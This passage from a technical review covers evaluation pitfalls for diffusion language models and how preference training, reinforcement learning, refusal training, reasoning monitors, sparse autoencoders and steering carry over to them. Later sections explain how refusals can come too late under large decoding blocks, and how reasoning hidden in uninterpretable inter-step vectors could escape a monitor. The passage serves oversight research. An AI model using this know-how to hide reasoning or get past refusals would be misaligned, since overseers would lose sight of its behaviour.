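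The baseline makes the gain look larger than it is. It filled 256 positions as a single block, two per pass, starting with those where the model's top prediction had the largest lead over the runner-up. On GSM8K, more than half of the runs with this setting produced only end-of-text symbols. Lee and colleagues explain that most of LLaDA's training examples for such tasks were short answers followed by long padding, so the model is very confident about padding. They don't report how often this happened on TruthfulQA, but accuracy there also dropped sharply as the block size approached the full length.

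| Method on TruthfulQA, 256 positions | Runs per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Largest margin first, one block | 1 | 28.36% |
| Random order, one block | 1 | 42.40% |
| Ordinary blocks, average of five sizes | 1 | 39.59% |
| HEX | 5 | 45.91% |
| HEX | 25 | 57.46% |

The gain over ordinary block decoding is 18 points, not 29, and it takes 25 times as many runs. The gain also depends on output length. Shortening the output to 128 positions raised the single-run average by nine points, to 48.74%. At that length, the 25-run vote reached 53.80%, a gain of only five points over a single run.

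Voting over different block sizes seems to help more than repeating runs at one block size. On GSM8K, HEX reached 88.10%, compared with 79.53% for 25 runs at one block size. Lee and colleagues don't give the same comparison for TruthfulQA or test an autoregressive model that votes over 25 answers. Their results also suggest that probability can be a poor guide for choosing an answer. When they chose the most probable of the five answers instead of the most common, accuracy on TruthfulQA was 28.07%, worse than a typical single run.

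Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models*, varied the settings one at a time.

- **Length.** With one token per pass, LLaDA and Dream improved on arithmetic and coding up to 256 or 512 positions, then mostly levelled off or got worse. Their translations got worse almost throughout as the length grew.
- **Passes.** With the length fixed at 1,024, both models did badly on arithmetic and code with few passes and improved steadily as the number rose.
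- **Block size.** Between 8 and 128 tokens, at one token per pass, it made little difference except on the programming test MBPP.
- **Tokens per pass within a block.** LLaDA's code kept improving all the way down to one token per pass. Its arithmetic gained less beyond four tokens per pass.

The finding on block size fits Lee and colleagues' results, in which LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K stayed between 71% and 78% for blocks of 8 to 128 tokens but fell to 23% when the whole output was a single block of 256 tokens.

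Differences in scoring can also look like differences between models. Bertolani and colleagues followed each developer's own method for multiple-choice tests. They used random masks for Dream and LLaDA, but for Fast-dLLM v2 and a smaller model, SDLM, they masked the whole answer and scored it in one pass, which treats the words as independent. Fast-dLLM v2 got 30.8% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, while Dream got 73.8%. Bertolani and colleagues attribute the low score to a weakness of the model, and the scoring can't be the whole explanation, since SDLM got 69.7% with the same method. Still, finding out how much of the gap comes from the models would require scoring both the same way.

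Their main comparison also reports each model's best score across all the settings tried. This favours models with more settings to try, unless the evaluator chooses the settings on separate questions.

### What a fair comparison has to report

A score for a diffusion model means little without the following details:

- the exact model, and whether it is a base or an instruction-tuned version
- the output length, block size and number of passes or tokens per pass
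- the filling rule, with any threshold, and the temperature
- whether the sampler can revise or remask tokens, and how often
- the number of runs per question and how the evaluator combined them
- for scores based on probability, the formula and the number of samples
- how the evaluator chose the settings, and on which questions
- the total computation, as well as the time

The last item matters because models with equal accuracy can use very different amounts of computation. When Bertolani and colleagues measured the computation used to generate GSM8K answers, Dream used about 1,200 times as much as the autoregressive Qwen3-8B, while Fast-dLLM v2 used less than twice as much.

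With those details in place, the common methods sort as follows.

| Method | Does it transfer? | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Checking answers or claims against facts, a source or an answer key | Yes | Broken text and refusals need separate counts |
| Running generated code | Yes | Too few passes can hide a model's ability |
| Grading by an AI judge | Yes | A judge of fluency doesn't check facts |
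| Agreement among repeated answers, compared as text | Yes | Some filling rules make answers too similar |
| Perplexity on real text | With changes | Use DUEL for a fixed filling rule; otherwise label the result as a bound |
| Multiple choice scored by probability | With changes | Use DUEL, or an ELBO with at least 128 samples |
| Token confidence | With changes | State whether it comes from commitment or the final pass |
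| ELBOs compared across kinds of diffusion model | Misleads | The bounds may differ in tightness |
| Generative perplexity at one setting | Misleads | Repetition improves the score |
| Gains over a single untested setting | Misleads | The baseline may have collapsed |

AI judges can assess correctness as well as style. In *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, a judge with a task rubric but no answer key separated LLaDA's and Dream's right solutions from their wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.91 on GSM8K and 0.96 on HumanEval. These benchmarks test mathematics and code, which a judge can check from the text alone, but it would still need a source to check an obscure date or birthplace.

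## Which alignment and monitoring methods still work for diffusion models?

Researchers developed most methods for shaping and checking a language model's behaviour with autoregressive models in mind. Some of these methods need the exact probability of a text, and others depend on the model writing its words in order. Preference training, reinforcement learning and steering have worked on diffusion models after some changes. Reading a model's written reasoning has also worked, but only in tests where the reasoning ran across many blocks. Hardly any of this work measured hallucination or calibration, so a benefit for either is plausible but has not been demonstrated.

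### Preference training

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. A popular method, direct preference optimization (DPO), compares the model with a frozen copy made before training. For a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, it minimises

loss = −log σ(s), where s = β · [log p(y₊) − log p_ref(y₊)] − β · [log p(y₋) − log p_ref(y₋)]

Here p is the probability the model gives an answer, p_ref is the probability the frozen copy gives it, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model's probability, relative to the frozen copy's, rises more for the preferred answer than for the rejected one.

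An autoregressive model gets each of the four log-probabilities from a single pass, but a masked diffusion model has no cheap way to compute them. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, replaced each one with its ELBO, written B:

s = β · [B(y₊) − B_ref(y₊)] − β · [B(y₋) − B_ref(y₋)]

Each ELBO is an estimate from a few random maskings, so s is noisy. Because the loss is a curved function of s, this noise biases the loss even when the estimate of s is right on average. For example, suppose the true s is 1, which gives a loss of 0.31. If the estimate is equally likely to be 3 or −1, its average is still 1, but the losses are 0.05 and 1.31, which average 0.68, more than twice the true loss.

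Zhu and colleagues prove that the bias is at most the standard deviation of the estimated s, and that the variance it adds to the loss for one pair is at most four times the variance of s (both averaged over the training pairs). Reducing the noise in s therefore limits both problems. They do this in three ways:

- They use more random maskings per ELBO, eight by default.
- They draw a new masking level each time instead of masking the text several times at one level.
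- They give the model and its frozen copy the same maskings, so that much of the noise cancels in the subtraction.

LLaDA 1.5, which is LLaDA-8B trained on 350,000 pairs, beat LLaDA on all nine of the paper's tests. The table shows results for variations of the method. Arena-Hard gives models difficult requests and measures how often a judge prefers their answers.

| Setting | Variance of s | Variance added to the gradient | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
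|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | – | 78.6 | 49.4 | 10.0 |
| 1 masking | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 4 maskings | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8 maskings | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| 4 maskings, all at one level | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 4 maskings, different for the frozen copy | 2,183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

Preference training helps more with more maskings, adding 1.5 points on GSM8K with one masking and 4.7 with eight. In the last row, using different maskings for the frozen copy made s about a thousand times as noisy, yet GSM8K fell by less than a point and Arena-Hard rose. Zhu and colleagues suggest that independent maskings might expose the model to more varied data. A simpler explanation, supported by their own figures, is that training follows the gradient, and the variance added to the gradient was lower in this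 setting than with a single masking. The variance of s is therefore an imperfect guide to how well training will go.

Using eight maskings takes about eight times as much computation as using one, though Zhu and colleagues report that the total was under 0.5% of the computation used for LLaDA's original training.

Training on the ELBO also adjusts the model's probabilities for filling positions in random order, but users usually get text from a sampler that fills the most confident positions first. The gains show that enough of the adjustment carries over to this sampler to be useful.

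None of the nine tests measures hallucination, and Zhu and colleagues warn that LLaDA 1.5 may still produce false or unsupported content. Each study of LLaDA's calibration tested either the original model or LLaDA 1.5, but not both, so they don't show whether preference training changed the model's calibration.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and learn from their scores. In one widely used method, GRPO, a training round goes as follows:

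1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward r, such as 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise.
3. Each answer gets an "advantage", its reward minus the group's average.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable.

Step 4 requires the probability of each answer and how it would change with the model's weights. An autoregressive model can compute both in one pass. If a diffusion model wrote the answer in 128 passes, an exact calculation would have to go back through all 128. Estimating the ELBO with 128 samples, as in LLaDA's evaluation, also takes too much compute to repeat throughout training.

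Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *d1*, use a much rougher estimate. They mask the whole answer, hide a random selection of the question's tokens, run the model once, and add up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens:

log p(answer | question) ≈ Σ log p(xᵢ | partly hidden question, fully masked answer)

Hiding a different part of the question at each update gives a slightly different estimate. This acts as regularisation, so the model can learn more from each batch of answers before generating new ones.

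The estimate treats the answer's tokens as independent, the same assumption that makes a sampler pair Einstein's birth year with Marie Curie's birthplace. In the earlier example with two laureates, suppose the group contains all four combinations of birth year and city. The two true sentences have positive advantages, and the two false ones have negative advantages of the same size. Each year and each city appears once in a rewarded sentence and once in a penalised one, so the updates cancel and the model learns nothing about which year belongs with which city.

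In practice, the method still improved LLaDA-8B. These scores are for answers of up to 256 tokens, and the sudokus are 4×4.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 32.4% | 19.5% | 6.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 37.2% | 31.3% | 12.9% |
| 1,000 worked solutions, then reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 38.6% | 32.0% | 16.7% |

Zhao and colleagues trained a separate model for each task and reported its best result from several points in training, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are. But the rise on Countdown is too big to explain that way, so a poor estimate of the probability can evidently be good enough to learn from.

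Later methods try to improve on it in different ways. For LLaDA2.1, Bie and colleagues went back to the ELBO but computed the contributions of many blocks in a single pass, which made training on long texts affordable. Another approach is to use the probability of the run that produced the answer:

log p(run) = Σ [ log p(positions chosen at the step) + log p(tokens placed there) ], summing over the steps

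*Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds that including the term for positions greatly improves results. With a fixed filling rule, that term disappears and the sum is the exact probability that DUEL computes. According to *GDSD* (2026), such methods avoid the ELBO's bias but often require changes to the model's architecture or need more and more computation as the number of steps grows.

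Kunde, Doudi and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages*, avoid computing the probability of the whole answer. They treat each denoising step as a separate decision with its own advantage. They estimate how promising a half-finished text is by having the model fill all the remaining blanks in one pass. To save computation, they use entropy to select which steps to learn from. One-pass completions contain more mismatched words when more of the text is blank, so the estimates are probably least reliable for the early steps, which can determine what the answer is about.

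### Does reward training make confidence less reliable?

DiffusionGemma's second training stage aims for both higher rewards and faster generation. The model first writes its own answers using many denoising steps. Training then makes the well-rewarded answers more likely and teaches the model to reach them in fewer steps. This raised its average score on GPQA Diamond and a coding test by ten points and increased the number of tokens per pass from 5 to nearly 20.

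Generation gets faster because entropy falls. As the model becomes more confident, the sampler's stopping rule takes effect earlier, so the teacher's runs get shorter, and the model learns from those shorter runs. According to *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, it is worth continuing training after the reward has levelled off, because entropy keeps falling and generation keeps getting faster.

That is a reason to worry about calibration. If accuracy stays the same while confidence rises, an overconfident model becomes more overconfident, though an underconfident one would become better calibrated. The report's main results cover scores and speed, and no published study seems to compare the model's calibration before and after this stage. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested uncertainty scores only on the finished model, so their results can't show whether this stage made its confidence more or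 less reliable.

Research on autoregressive models suggests that the worry is justified. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers causes severe overconfidence, and offers a proof that training for accuracy alone leads the model to put all its probability on a single correct answer. Maximizing accuracy doesn't require this, since a model that divided its probability among several correct answers would score just as well, but the training goal also doesn't reward the model for staying unsure when it should.

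*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that GRPO made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more confident in its answers and narrowed the gap in average probability between right and wrong ones. The paper calls this miscalibration, but the narrower gap also suggests that the model's confidence became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, which temperature scaling can't fix.

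Lowering DiffusionGemma's entropy has the additional benefit of making it faster. A direct test would measure ECE and AUROC at several points during the second stage. It would need a sampler with many steps and no early stopping, because earlier versions of the model often fall into repetitive loops with the fast sampler.

### Refusals

Training also teaches models to decline harmful requests. In an autoregressive model, this training often mainly affects the first few tokens of the answer. Once the model has written "I can't help with that", the rest of the answer follows from it.

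A diffusion model doesn't have to fill in the opening tokens first. If the sampler has already committed to later words, the opening has to fit them, and a refusal there may come too late to affect the rest. The risk depends on decoding settings such as block size. With blocks of 32 tokens, the model finishes the first block before starting the next, so a refusal in the opening can guide most of the answer, as it would in an autoregressive model. With one block of several hundred tokens, the model can commit to words much later in the answer before it fills in the opening.

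The natural remedy, proposed in *A2D* (2025), is to train the model to refuse at any position and any stage of denoising. Masked diffusion suits this training because it already masks a random fraction of tokens at random positions, so the same example can teach the model what to do when the answer is blank, half written or nearly complete.

A safety test of a diffusion model should cover several block sizes and filling orders, because good behaviour under one sampler doesn't guarantee good behaviour under another. It should also count refusals of harmless requests. A test that counted only refusals, for example, would score Dream's stock reply about medications as a success.

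### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can have a second model, called a monitor, read it for signs of misbehaviour. This works best if the reasoning led to the answer. An autoregressive model at least writes its answer after its reasoning, though it could have computed the answer internally before writing the reasoning.

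A masked diffusion model may fix the answer at the end of a response before the reasoning above it, as Yeom and colleagues often found with LLaDA-8B. The finished text doesn't show this order, but the sampler could easily record it. LLaDA fixes each token only once, so recording the step at which each token was fixed is enough to capture the whole order. Yeom and colleagues used this information to classify responses. It could also alert a monitor that an explanation came after the answer, though that use is untested.

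DiffusionGemma is more complicated because its tokens can change on every pass. It also carries blended token vectors, along with text, from one step to the next. If people can't interpret these vectors, the model could do a lot of reasoning in them that never appears in words.

Engels and colleagues estimated each model's "opaque serial depth", the longest chain of calculation it can perform without passing through something a person can read. Their upper estimate was 21,235 for Gemma 4 and 608,016 for DiffusionGemma, 28.6 times as much. The DiffusionGemma estimate assumes 48 denoising steps, but the model usually takes 12 to 16. If people can interpret the state between steps, each step counts separately and the estimate drops to 23,571, 1.1 times Gemma 4's.

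To test whether people can interpret the vectors, the researchers removed most of the information from them. They kept only the eight most probable tokens at each position in one test, and only tokens with a probability above 3% in another. Neither change lowered the model's scores on mathematics, science and coding. They then examined the remaining tokens on 800 prompts from real users. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of the tokens matched, or were similar in meaning to, a token that ended up within ten positions in the finished text, even in the first steps. The vectors therefore seem to hold mostly guesses about the wording.

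The matching rule is lenient because a common word such as "the" will usually appear within ten positions by chance. The scores are also averages, so the removed information could still matter for a few problems, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge.

The researchers also tested monitoring directly, using a published set of tests in which a monitor reads a model's reasoning and answer. In some tests, they change the prompt in a way that alters the model's behaviour, and the monitor has to detect the effect from the response. In others, every solution must use one of a few known methods, and the monitor has to find evidence of one. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 were about equally easy to monitor, even though DiffusionGemma's reasoning was shorter, which normally makes monitoring harder.

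This is the best evidence that monitoring transfers, but it has gaps. The researchers left out five tests because one or both models hardly reacted to the changed prompt. They also got no result for hidden misbehaviour, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the one test designed to provoke it. Most importantly, the tests didn't show how well a monitor would work when the reasoning and the answer share a block, because the responses ran over many 256-token blocks, which DiffusionGemma writes from left to right. This gap will matter more if future models use larger blocks.

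### What a monitor could learn from the drafts

The intermediate drafts can contain steps that the finished text leaves out, so someone who reads only the final answer can miss them. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units position. In some runs, the model first put the 3 in its draft, used it to work out the later numbers, and replaced it with "Gold" once those numbers had stopped changing.

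Other drafts show when the model makes its choices. When asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, DiffusionGemma had a good estimate of its answer's length after one step, before it had settled on the words. When it wrote code, it often worked out the main logic before the variable names and comments above it. In the question about square numbers between 400 and 800, the draft at step 3 mixed two versions of the answer, one with a two-digit number and one with a single digit, with the rest of the sentence shifted by one position between them.

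Drafts could also help identify explanations written after the model has already settled on an answer. If the answer settles in one step and the argument for it takes many more, the model probably didn't use the argument to reach the answer. Engels and colleagues suggest studying this but haven't measured how often it happens.

A monitor would plausibly do better with the drafts, but in the published tests it read only the finished text. Including the drafts would make the monitor's input much longer and take more compute to process. Mixed drafts are also hard to read, because the monitor would have to work out which words belong to which version.

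Engels and colleagues caution that the results may be specific to DiffusionGemma, whose design keeps the vectors close to those of real words. A model with a different design, or one trained with much more reinforcement learning, might pass along information that people can't interpret.

### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability research looks inside the network instead of at its output. One of its standard tools, the sparse autoencoder, is a small network that breaks an activation x into a few components from a large learned dictionary:

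x ≈ h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + h₃v₃ + …, with most of the h values equal to zero

Each direction v is called a feature, and h is how strongly it is present. Ideally, a feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic or a tone. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 features on six layers each of Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and did the same for Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B for comparison.

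An autoregressive model computes a token's activations only once, from the tokens before it. In a diffusion model, the activations change depending on which other positions are still masked. The researchers therefore masked texts at random levels and trained one set of autoencoders on the masked positions and another on the visible ones.

Both kinds reproduced the activations well. A language model could also describe many of the features accurately enough for another model to predict which texts would activate them. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction loses information, and in Qwen this made predictions worse. In Dream's early layers, it unexpectedly sometimes made them slightly better. Wang and colleagues also saw this improvement in LLaDA.

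They then tracked Dream's features through 128 denoising steps on 800 GSM8K questions, with Dream filling in one token per step. For each position, they compared the strongest features at consecutive steps. The results depended on the order in which Dream filled in the tokens.

| Filling order | Accuracy | Positions still masked | Positions already filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8% | Features change little | Features change little |
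| Largest margin between top two tokens | 56% | Features change early, then settle | Features in deep layers keep changing |
| Lowest entropy | 59% | Features change early, then settle | Features in deep layers keep changing |

Wang and colleagues suggest that these patterns could help predict which orders work well, but this is a guess based on only three orders, two of them very similar. The evidence is stronger that a token's internal representation keeps changing after the token itself is fixed. Any tool that reads a diffusion model's activations, including the classifiers that Chiu and Liu trained to predict correctness, therefore gives a result for a particular step, so researchers have to report the step along with the layer.

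Other interpretability tools have had less success or haven't been tried. The "logit lens" converts activations into the tokens they most resemble. Engels and colleagues used it to read the vectors that DiffusionGemma passes between steps, but struggled to get it to work on the network's intermediate layers. They list several other methods as open problems, including swapping activations between denoising steps to see which ones affect the answer.

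### Steering

Researchers can also use a feature to change what a model writes, by adding its direction to the activations:

x_steered = x + α · m · v

Here α sets the strength and m adjusts it to the text. This changes each position's activation once in an autoregressive model, but in a diffusion model the researcher can repeat it at every denoising step, either at all positions or only at those still masked.

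Wang and colleagues did this over 30 denoising steps, at all positions for Dream but only at masked positions for LLaDA. Their overall score adds the increase in the intended concept to 0.3 times the relative fall in perplexity, so text that stays fluent scores higher. The table compares Dream with Qwen and gives Dream's results for both kinds of autoencoder.

| Layer | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream, from masked positions | Dream, from visible positions |
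|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Steering clearly works on diffusion models, but it is less certain that it works better on them than on autoregressive models. Wang and colleagues tried the same range of strengths on both kinds of model, but they steered Dream's activations many times over, so part of its lead may come from more total steering. Dream's best score, at layer 27, also includes an 18% fall in perplexity, which could mean the text was better or more repetitive.

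In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025), Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues found that steering had the most effect in the early denoising steps and in the middle to late layers. The timing result fits the theory of critical windows, but a single date or name can settle late in a run, so steering aimed at one fact might need different timing.

Wang and colleagues note that earlier research used such features to reduce hallucinations in autoregressive models. The same approach might work on a diffusion model, but in their experiments they steered general concepts and didn't test whether the text was true.

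Steering an assistant model this way would probably require new autoencoders for the deepest layers. Wang and colleagues took autoencoders trained on the base version of Dream and used them on the instruction-tuned version. The autoencoders worked almost as well as newly trained ones in five of the six layers, but failed at layer 27, where steering had worked best.
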